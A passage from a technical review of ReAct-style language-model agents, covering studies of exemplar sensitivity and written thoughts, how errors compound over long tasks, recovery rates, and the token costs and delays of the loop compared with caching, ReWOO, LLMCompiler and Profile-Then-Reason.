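| Both exemplars from another chore | Two "put" exemplars for a heating game | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

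When both exemplars came from another type of chore, no model completed more than 6.6% of the games. GPT-4 fell from 14 successes in 60 games to none, and Claude from 34 to four, drops too large for sampling error to explain. Even with the thoughts moved to the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars were switched in this way.

Verma and colleagues find this surprising because the chores share up to 80% of their actions, but the actions missing from the exemplars may be the ones that matter. The prompt consists of a sentence introducing the examples, the two exemplars and the new task, with no list of valid commands. For heating games, the exemplars showed the plain "put" chore, and the one printed in the paper uses only the commands to go somewhere, open something, take an object and put it down. The model would have had no example of how to word a command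 to heat something, and the game's uninformative error message would not have helped. A person who reasons well might also fail under these conditions.

The results with one matching exemplar fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell sharply, to 17.9%, but the changes for the other three models were within the margin of error. One exemplar of the right task, with the right commands in it, was apparently enough for most of the models.

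Two smaller experiments are harder to explain by missing commands. In one, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw exemplars of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two objects. It already had every command it needed, yet success fell from 52% to 9%. This is the paper's best evidence that a model was copying a sequence instead of working out what to do. However, the paper does not specify whether the 52% is for one-object or two-object games, and if it is for one-object games, part of the fall reflects a harder chore. In the other experiment, the exemplars showed heating chores, which also involve picking up and placing an object, and the new task was a plain "put" chore. Success fell from 18% to zero, a loss of only about four games, since the 134 games were spread over six types of chore.

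The synonym test has a different problem, which is that its exemplars appear to have been garbled. The researchers replaced 36 names in the exemplars with synonyms, changing "cabinet" to "cupboard", for example, while the game kept its original vocabulary. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5-Instruct was unharmed at 47.6%. The printed exemplar suggests that the replacement software also changed letters inside longer words, so that "potato" became "saucepanato" and the command "open" became "oballpointpen". A model that imitated this exemplar closely would have typed a meaningless command at every closed cabinet or fridge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's collapse may therefore have had little to do with synonyms, and it is impressive that GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did so well despite these errors.

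Verma and colleagues claim that ReAct forces people to write examples specific to each instance of a task, but their results support a weaker claim, that the models needed an example of the right type of task. Giving the examples a different goal location and some pointless moves made no clear difference to any model. A single prompt with one example of each type of chore worked about as well as the original for the three models that could fit it into their context windows. Such examples are easy to supply in a game with six types of chore, but needing them is a serious limitation for a general assistant, whose designers cannot list the types of task in advance.

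The original paper claimed only that ReAct generalises to "new task instances", not to new types of task. The collapse is consistent with that claim but shows how narrow it was.

### Taking the thoughts away

One change in the 2024 paper came close to directly comparing an agent with thoughts to one without, though none was meant to. The printed exemplar with two failed commands contains no thoughts, and the models wrote thoughts only if their exemplars contained some. With this prompt, GPT-4 rose from 23.3% to 50% and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 27.6% to 43.3%, while the other two models stayed about the same. But the prompt also showed the models two mistakes to avoid, so the absence of thoughts may not be the only reason for the improvement.

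In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added the comparison missing from their earlier work, an action-only prompt made from the same exemplars. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 34.3% without thoughts and 27.6% with them, GPT-3.5-Instruct 44% and 50.7%, and Claude 3 Opus 43.3% and 56.6%. All three differences are within the margin of error. The exception was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 70% without thoughts and 26.7% with them.

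These results show that PaLM-540B's large gain from thoughts did not carry over automatically to other models, and for GPT-4 the reversal is far too large to be chance. They do not show that thoughts are generally useless. For three of the four models, a plan at the start also scored higher than no thoughts at all. GPT-3.5-Instruct, for example, reached 61.9% with the plan and 44% without any thoughts. (The 2025 paper also raises this model's original ReAct score from 44.7% to 50.7%, which makes its gain from moving the thoughts smaller and less certain.)

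This setup may also have been a poor measure of the newer chat models. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the surrounding program could not interpret. Bhambri and colleagues decided against a more forgiving program so that all the models would be treated alike, so a zero can reflect a formatting problem rather than poor planning. A prompt that asks for free-form thoughts may also produce more stray text than one that asks only for commands, which would put ReAct at a disadvantage. This might explain some of GPT-4's result, though Bhambri and colleagues did not test this.

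The 95% confidence intervals in the 2025 paper appear to be calculated for 100 games per test. The range for GPT-4's 43.3%, for example, is 33.6% to 53.0%, but with 60 games it would be roughly 31% to 56%. The printed ranges are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude and too wide for the GPT-3.5 models.

Bhambri and colleagues extended the work to WebShop, the simulated shopping site, which partly answers the objection that the first paper used only one environment. ReAct succeeded on between 1% and 7.2% of tasks depending on the model, compared with 40% in the original ReAct paper, and the action-only prompt was just as far below its original score. The researchers suggest that choosing shopping instructions at random removed any similarity to the exemplar. This is not very convincing, because Yao and colleagues also used a single exemplar for 500 instructions, most of which cannot have resembled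 it closely. Because every prompt failed more than 90% of the time, the differences between them are weak evidence about the value of thoughts.

### Repeats by other groups

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, cite the 2024 paper among the evidence that ReAct often brings limited benefits. In their tests, a ReAct thought plans the next action, such as taking a spray bottle the agent has just found. Their alternative, ReflAct, keeps a thought before every action but uses it to describe, in a sentence, the agent's current state in relation to its goal. They also tested an agent that writes a plan at the first step and no thoughts afterwards, which resembles the prompt with all thoughts moved to the start.

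*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) repeated these comparisons with three of the same models. The table shows the percentage of the 134 ALFWorld games that each agent completed.

| Model and year of test | No thoughts | Plan at start only | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
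| GPT-4o-mini, 2026 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2026 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2025 | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

GPT-4o completed at least three quarters of the games here with every prompt, but it scored zero in the program used by Bhambri and colleagues. The surrounding program and the wording of the instructions can evidently matter more than the presence of thoughts.

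ReAct beat the agent without thoughts in all seven rows, but usually not by much. In the 2026 tests it won two or three more games out of 134. Only the gap for Llama-3.1-70B clearly exceeds sampling error on its own. ReAct's advantage was larger on ScienceWorld, a text game in which many experiments require steps in a strict order. There it ranged from about 5 to 20 percentage points across the same seven pairings of model and test.

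The plan at the start did about as well as ReAct in most of the ALFWorld rows, which supports Verma and colleagues' finding that thoughts need not alternate with actions in this game. On ScienceWorld, the plan scored below ReAct in all seven comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that all the guidance can be moved to the start only because ALFWorld does not change on its own while the agent works.

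The ReflAct results are some of the best evidence that the content of thoughts matters. With GPT-4o, the new kind of thought added eight or nine points on ALFWorld in both studies. The gain was less consistent for other models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31 points in the 2025 test but only six in the repeat. In the repeat, ReflAct also scored slightly below ReAct on ScienceWorld with GPT-4o.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether thoughts affect the next action. They measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities over possible actions, which is zero when one action has all the probability and higher when the probability is spread over several. The average was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct thoughts. In a task that involved heating an apple, inserting a false or conflicting thought made unsuitable actions more likely. This is evidence against the suggestion that models ignore what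 they write, though only for one small model. It also helps explain why the overall gains are modest. Thoughts helped the agent complete some games that the action-only agent had failed, but caused it to fail others that the action-only agent had completed.

Both repeats kept worked examples in the prompt, so they do not show how an agent would perform with instructions alone. More recent prompts rely less on the example. The ALFWorld prompt in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) still includes one, but it also lists the available actions, specifies the output format and explains that "Nothing happened" means the last command was invalid. A model given this prompt no longer has to learn the commands from the example, so a mismatched example should do less harm.

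All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The results apply to models that need a prompt to elicit their thoughts, and they may not hold for models already trained to reason before they act.

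## How errors build up over many steps

A ReAct agent chooses one action at a time. The prompt format doesn't make it check that the next action is part of a complete plan for reaching the goal, and any mistake stays in its context for the rest of the attempt. These weaknesses matter little on a question that needs two or three searches, but on a task with dozens of steps, an agent can fail even if it gets almost every step right.

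### The simple calculation and a version with repairs

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 0.36, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right fails nearly two thirds of its 20-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

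H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 14 steps when p is 0.95, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps.

Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration, and real agents break them. In particular, the observation after each action gives the agent a chance to notice a mistake and repair it. Let r be the probability that it repairs a given mistake, and suppose that an unrepaired mistake still ruins the task. A step now does no lasting harm if it is right, or if it is wrong and the agent repairs it, so the chance of completing n steps is

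(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.975, and the agent completes 20 steps about 60% of the time.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 20 steps, no repairs | Success over 20 steps, half of mistakes repaired | Steps at 50% success, no repairs | Steps at 50% success, half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 60% | 14 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% | 69 | 138 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99% | 693 | 1,386 |

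Repairing half of the mistakes has the same effect as making half as many. The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly. The formula can overestimate success because repairs take extra steps and most loops have a step limit, but it can also underestimate success because some mistakes don't matter.

### How often agents recover

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, some 200 steps long. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. This rate is per run, not per mistake, so it is not exactly r.

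The rate was 72% in software engineering and only 19% in tasks at a computer terminal. Yet the software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes, and their written reasoning overlooked the first one in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher rate in software to tests, which expose errors and confirm fixes, while the terminal tasks offered less such feedback. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove this explanation, but it suggests that r depends on the environment as well as the model.

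Feedback also has to change what the agent does next. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or roughly 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it.

The assumption that steps are independent also fails. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Mistakes may cluster because a bad edit leaves the files in a broken state, because a hard part of a task causes several errors in a row, or because the model imitates its own mistakes. These rates alone don't distinguish between those causes.

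### Repetition, lost subgoals and dead ends

The most visible failure is an agent that repeats the same action, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists as "Step Loop". The repetition is usually a symptom of an earlier mistake. When Rahman and colleagues used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes, faulty actions such as rejected commands and repeats made up 45% of the total. Only 35% of these faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier ones. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new. An agent that keeps typing a command that fails may have gone wrong much earlier, for example by assuming the computer had a certain tool installed.

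An agent can also lose track of a subgoal. Sinha and colleagues quote an annotator's account of a failed ALFWorld game in which the agent's notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had done at each. Its later notes left out the same details, so it had no reliable record of what it still had to do.

Uninformative search results cause a third kind of failure, as they did in ReAct's original HotpotQA tests. In a failed WebShop run that Sinha and colleagues also quote, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant products. An empty or irrelevant result shows that the query failed but gives little help in choosing a better one.

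### Imitating earlier mistakes

Training teaches a language model to continue a text plausibly, so when the text so far is full of mistakes, the model may add another. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they designed a task to isolate it that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

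The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns fell too. Carrying forward a wrong total cannot explain this drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model properly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

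The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy fell even with an error-free history, the cause would be the length of the context. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Greater size had therefore largely solved the problem of length, but not self-conditioning.

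Prompting for a chain of thought did not remove the effect, which suggests that ReAct's prompted thoughts may not remove it either. Native reasoning removed it, at least in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate their effects. Deleting old turns also helped models without native reasoning, but this is possible only because the task requires only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning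 models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

This is strong evidence that a model's own errors can cause further errors. The evidence that native reasoning prevents these further errors comes from only one family of models and one artificial task. In real work, a model that no longer imitates a bad edit still has to find and undo it. Sinha and colleagues also estimate that about 48% of annotated failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants, resemble self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so these estimates may include agents that were stuck for other reasons.

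### Tests of newer models in a ReAct loop

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on questions about databases and documents, running each in the same plain ReAct loop with no separate planner. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 70.4% of the questions that needed one database call and 52.4% of those that needed a chain of two to five.

The average chain had about two calls, so the simple formula predicts 0.704², or about 50%. The prediction for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is also close, at 36% against a measured 36.9%. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.1%, and the formula predicts 25%. The two sets contain different questions, so close agreement may be partly luck. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains got longer.

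Naik and colleagues also recorded where each attempt first went wrong. On the one-call questions, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong tool 7% of the time and gave the right tool the wrong input another 11%. In a further 11% of cases, it made the correct call but gave a wrong answer. About 62% of these last errors were hallucinations, and in the rest the model misread the result or cut it short. In a longer chain, a misread value can become the input to the next call.

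Five calls is a short run for an agent. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on two jobs that involve following a long rulebook. One was to assign diagnosis codes to 1,000 hospital discharge summaries, using manuals of more than 3,000 pages. The other was to work out the offense level, a number that helps determine the sentence, in 200 US federal criminal cases.

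| Method (GPT-5) | All diagnosis codes correct (%) | Offense level correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One round of retrieval | 1 | 7.5 |
| Several rounds of retrieval | 1 | 11 |
| ReAct with tools for browsing the manuals | 1 | 15.5 |
| Specialised agents working in stages | 0.7 | 14.5 |

The staged agents were at a disadvantage in sentencing, where a content filter ended 35 of the 200 cases early.

Exact scoring is demanding because the average summary required about 13 codes. An agent that got each one right 90% of the time would produce a perfect set only about a quarter of the time. But the ReAct agent found just 27% of the correct codes, and it identified the primary diagnosis in 20% of cases, less than half the rate of a single round of retrieval.

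Soni and colleagues sorted 50 failed ReAct runs by the first visible error. In 38, the agent's work became inconsistent with the rules as a whole, often because it chose the wrong family of codes early and then worked sensibly within it. In seven, the agent stopped too soon, for example before checking for secondary diagnoses. In the other five, it missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction in the offense level. Early mistakes are hard to correct because each later observation can look normal.

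### Early repairs: self-criticism and tree search

Soon after ReAct appeared, researchers tried to fix these problems by adding extra steps around the loop. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) lets the agent try again after a failure. The model writes a short criticism of what went wrong, and the program includes it in the next prompt. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe this as verbal feedback held in memory, and note that such methods still follow a single trajectory in which errors can accumulate.

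Reflexion lets an agent learn from a failed attempt without changing the model's weights. It needs at least one more full attempt, a signal that the first one failed, and an environment that can start again. The agent's criticism of its own attempt may also be wrong. Retrying can help even without criticism. An agent with a 36% chance of success on each attempt has about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, so a fair test of self-criticism has to compare it with plain retries.

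Tree search explores alternatives within an attempt. The program asks the model for several possible next actions, scores them, continues from the most promising one and goes back if that path fails. This lets the agent recover from an early mistake, but the number of paths grows quickly. Three options at each of five steps make 3⁵ = 243 paths, so a practical search can follow only some of them and depends on good scores to choose which. The program must also be able to restore an earlier state, which is easy in a text game but may be impossible after a real payment.

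A simpler approach is to run several complete attempts and keep the best. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge the attempts. Choosing among about five attempts per task raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, choosing among about three raised it only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

### How long a task current agents complete

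Newer models outperform most of the models that produced these failure rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), this was about 12 hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.6. For the previous version, released two and a half months earlier, it was about five hours.

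The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to show where the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) was using would take a person eight hours or more. The 12-hour figure is also for a 50% success rate, which is far from reliable. If the simple formula held, the task length at 90% success would be ln(0.9)/ln(0.5), or about 15%, of the length at 50%, which is a little under two hours for Opus 4.6.

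In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit, though it judged the model unlikely to handle multi-week research projects fully and reliably. In November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results.

The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) likewise found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*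 that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

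## What the loop costs in tokens and time

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a ReAct program has to resend the whole trajectory at every step. In the original design, nearly all the tokens the model processes are repeated from earlier steps.

### How the input grows

Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each step adds s tokens of thought, action and observation. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + s, and the nth reads P + (n − 1)s. Together, n calls read

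nP + s·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With P = 2,000, s = 500 and n = 20, the model reads the starting prompt 20 times, which takes 40,000 tokens, and the growing record of steps takes another 95,000. The total is 135,000, although the last and longest prompt contains only 11,500 tokens. Because the second term grows with the square of n, twice as many calls need about 3.5 times as much input, or 470,000 tokens.

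Verma and colleagues used about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens to run ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games, or roughly 104,000 input and 1,100 output tokens per game. If a game used all 49 turns, that input would average about 2,100 tokens per prompt. Failed games probably use the most tokens, because a stuck agent keeps sending ever longer prompts until it reaches the turn limit.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, but here the input is about 93 times larger. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input for the 134 games would cost $56 and the output $3.

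In the 20-call example, the input would cost $0.54. If the model writes 100 of the 500 tokens in each step, its output adds $0.04, for a total of $0.58.

### Why the steps add delay

The calls have to happen one after another. Each prompt contains the previous observation, so the model can't start until the tool has finished, and the tool can't start until the model has written its command. The total time is therefore a sum over all the steps:

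total time = Σ (time to read the prompt + time to write the reply + time to run the tool)

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of a model call: prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and decode, in which it generates the reply one token at a time. If each step takes two seconds of model time and one second of tool time, 20 consecutive steps take a minute, and extra computers don't help.

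Some of this waiting is unavoidable, because an agent may need one result to decide what to do next. But Enabe (2026) points out in *Profile-Then-Reason* that ReAct calls the model after every observation, even when the next step was predictable from the start.

### Prompt caching

During prefill, the model computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when it processes later tokens. These depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the keys and values for that part and reuse them. This works well for an agent loop, because each prompt is normally the previous one with text added to the end.

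Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a procedure that works like this in an agent loop:

1. The first request finds nothing in the cache, so the model processes the whole prompt. The system stores the result under a hash, a short code computed from all the text up to that point.
2. The second request contains the old prompt plus a new thought, action and observation. The system finds no match for the whole prompt, so it works backwards through it, one block of content at a time, until it finds the entry from the first request.
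3. The system loads the stored numbers, and the model processes only the new text.
4. The system stores an entry for the longer prompt, which the third request can use.

In the example, the first call writes 2,000 tokens to the cache and each of the other 19 writes 500, for a total of 11,500. The model reads the remaining 123,500 input tokens from the cache. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it, so writing costs about $0.058 and reading about $0.025. Caching cuts the input bill by 85%, from $0.54 to $0.08, and the whole bill from $0.58 to $0.12.

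| Calls | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42,500 | $0.17 | $0.04 |
| 20 | 135,000 | $0.54 | $0.08 |
| 40 | 470,000 | $1.88 | $0.20 |
| 200 | 10,350,000 | $41.40 | $2.56 |

The saving from caching is similar at other companies. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, $2.50 for cache writes and $0.20 for cache reads. The input for the same 20 calls would cost $0.27 without caching and $0.05 with it.

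In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex relies on caching, and says that with cache hits the cost of running the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. This is roughly true of the computation, but part of the customer's bill still grows quadratically, because the customer pays to read the whole history from the cache on every call. In the example with Opus 5.5, reading costs more than writing once a run reaches 49 calls.

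Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. If a program puts the current time at the top of each prompt, every call writes the whole prompt to the cache and no call reads from it. Input for the 20 calls would then cost $0.68, more than without caching. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost its cached text because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order. When a setting such as the working directory changes, Codex now adds a message at the end of the prompt instead of editing an earlier one.

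Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them. An agent that waits ten minutes for software tests has to pay to write its whole history to the cache again, unless the developer has paid more for a one-hour entry.

Lumer and colleagues measured how much caching saves on research tasks that require an agent to search the web many times. They ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method, with a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens. Caching cut the cost by 79% to 81% for GPT-5.2, 78% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% to 48% for GPT-4o and 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They filled the cache before the test sessions and recorded those tokens separately, so a single session that starts with an empty cache would save somewhat less.

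The effect on delay was smaller. With the best method for each model, the wait for the first token fell by 6% to 31%. Caching shortens only the prefill phase, so it doesn't speed up the model's writing or the tools. For GPT-4o, caching the full context made the wait 8.8% longer, possibly because storing search results added work.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that caching only the starting prompt gives the most consistent benefits. That result probably depends on their starting prompt being long. In the 20-call example, where the starting prompt is short and the history is long, caching only the starting prompt would cut the input cost by 26%, compared with 85% for caching everything.

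A cache also doesn't stop the context window from filling up. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing what has happened so far, a step Bolin calls compaction. Later calls then process less text, but the new text no longer matches the old cache entries, and the agent loses any detail missing from the shorter version.

### Planning every call first: ReWOO

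Before caching was common, researchers looked for ways to avoid the re-reading altogether. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into three parts. A language model called the planner writes the full list of tool calls before any are run. A worker runs the calls. A solver, also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

The planner can't know the results yet, so it refers to them by placeholders such as #E1, which the worker fills in later. For the question about the singer of Mother Love Bone, a plan could look like this:

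```
#E1 = Wikipedia[Mother Love Bone]
#E2 = LLM[Which member died just before "Apple" came out? Use #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
```

The second line uses a language model as a tool to pick the name out of the article. Apart from such tools, the system needs only two model calls. If C is the length of the instructions, S the exemplars and Q the question, and if step j adds a plan of length Pⱼ and a result of length Eⱼ, the total input is about

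2Q + 2C + S + Σ(Pⱼ + Eⱼ)

This grows in proportion to the number of steps, not its square. With the figures from the 20-call example, it comes to at most about 14,000 tokens instead of 135,000.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on GPT-3.5. Their token counts include the tokens used by language-model tools, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct.

| Test | ReAct tokens per question | ReWOO tokens per question | ReAct accuracy (%) | ReWOO accuracy (%) |
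|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9,795 | 1,986 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 4,213 | 1,341 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 1,874 | 1,089 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 1,686 | 1,287 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Physics questions | 2,163 | 1,226 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| Sports questions | 1,720 | 854 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

Xu and colleagues report that ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average. HotpotQA accounts for much of this, because ReAct's prompt for that test included six exemplars, which the model had to process again at every step, while its prompts for the other tests included only one. If each test counts equally, the average saving is 51%. They also report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the scores in their table differ by only 2.6 points on average. The larger figure looks like a relative increase. Only the gain on TriviaQA is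 clearly larger than chance would explain, and the model scored even higher on that test (80.6%) when it answered directly, without tools. The results still show that ReWOO saved tokens without a visible loss of accuracy.

The weakness of this design is that a placeholder can carry a result into a later step but can't change the plan. In the example about the Indiana Pacers' coach, ReAct's format allowed a second lookup after the first found nothing. ReWOO would have passed the empty result to the solver, which can't search again. Xu and colleagues tell the solver to use the evidence "with caution", and it can sometimes fill a gap from memory.

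Caching has also weakened the financial case for ReWOO. At Opus 5.5 prices, its 14,000 input tokens would cost about $0.06, compared with $0.08 for the ReAct loop with caching. ReWOO uses a tenth of the tokens but saves only about a third of the money. Caching has less effect on the time saved, since two model calls still take much less time than 20.

### Running calls in parallel: LLMCompiler

LLMCompiler focuses more on parallel execution. As Enabe describes it, a planner turns the request into a graph of tasks and their dependencies. A second component fetches tasks from the graph, and an executor runs compatible ones at the same time. The time spent on tools then depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks instead of the total number of tasks.

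For example, an agent can search for two board games at once to find out which came out first. Searching in parallel doesn't help with the question about the singer, because the second search needs a name from the first. Unexpected results are also a problem. If the search for the game *San Marco* returns a district of Venice, the original graph has no step for searching again, and calling the planner again brings back some of the delay.

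An ordinary agent loop can now get part of this benefit without a separate planner. Anthropic's interface, for instance, lets a model request several tool calls in one turn.

### Planning with limited repairs: Profile-Then-Reason

Enabe's own method, Profile-Then-Reason, allows for some surprises. In the first call, the model writes a workflow, its assumptions and some rules for adapting it, such as widening a threshold if a certain condition holds. A fixed program scores the workflow's risk and decides whether to switch those rules on. It then runs the tools in order, fills in missing inputs from earlier results and retries failed calls where it has a rule for doing so.

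After the last tool call, the program computes a trust score, which starts at 1 and drops with each failed, empty or very short result. If the score is too low, the model gets one chance to repair the workflow, and the program runs it again. A final model call writes the answer. The method therefore uses two or three model calls, however many tools it runs.

Enabe compared it with a ReAct agent limited to eight steps, using 50 questions per test and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The table shows scores averaged over the four models.

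| Test | Profile-Then-Reason, exact match (%) | ReAct, exact match (%) | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75.5 | 49.0 | ReAct |
| NQ-Open (Google search queries) | 35.2 | 6.0 | Profile-Then-Reason |
| StrategyQA | 73.0 | 66.0 | Profile-Then-Reason |
| GSM8K | 85.9 | 73.0 | ReAct |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.5 | 65.5 | ReAct |
| HotpotQA | 8.6 | 21.8 | Profile-Then-Reason |

Profile-Then-Reason scored higher in 16 of the 24 pairings of model and test, and its total cost was 12% lower ($6.29 against $7.12). The saving was small for a method designed to limit model calls because these questions needed few steps, which left little re-reading to avoid, and because writing a detailed plan adds to the cost.

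Each test had only 50 questions, so an accuracy gap of less than about 20 points for a single model could easily be chance. Some of the ReAct scores are also suspiciously low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none of the 50 NQ-Open questions right with ReAct, which suggests a problem with the loop or the answer format more than a lack of knowledge.

The result on HotpotQA fits the expected weakness, since the right second search often depends on a name that only the first search reveals. ReWOO did not have this trouble on the same kind of question. One likely reason is that its plans could call a language model to pull the name out of an article, while Profile-Then-Reason has only fixed rules between its tool calls. Profile-Then-Reason's trust score does not help much, because the program checks whether a result looks complete, not whether it is relevant, so an irrelevant article about a district of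 Venice would pass.

Enabe recommends planning in advance for predictable searches and using ReAct when each result may change the next step. This distinction may not be enough to choose a method. On the algebra problems, which hardly need a search, GPT-5.4 fell from 78% with ReAct to 32% with Profile-Then-Reason, perhaps because the rigid plan format interfered with its reasoning.

### How native reasoning changes the bill

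The totals so far leave out native reasoning, the text a model is trained to produce before it answers or acts, without being prompted to. Users can't switch it off on Opus 5.5, although the model may skip it on easy requests.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company charges for all reasoning tokens as output, even when it shows the user only a summary or nothing, so a customer can't work out the bill from the visible text. On recent models, earlier reasoning also stays in the context by default, and Anthropic charges for it again as input on each later call, at a lower rate if it comes from the cache.

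A ReAct thought also used tokens when the model wrote it and again every time the model re-read it. Native reasoning differs mainly in amount. Suppose the model produces 1,000 reasoning tokens in each of the 20 calls and keeps them all. Each step then adds 1,500 tokens instead of 500, which raises the total input to 325,000 tokens. The model writes 30,500 of these to the cache and reads 294,500 from it.

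| Opus 5.5, 20 calls with caching | Without reasoning | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| Cache reads | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| Output | $0.04 | $0.44 |
| Total | $0.12 | $0.65 |

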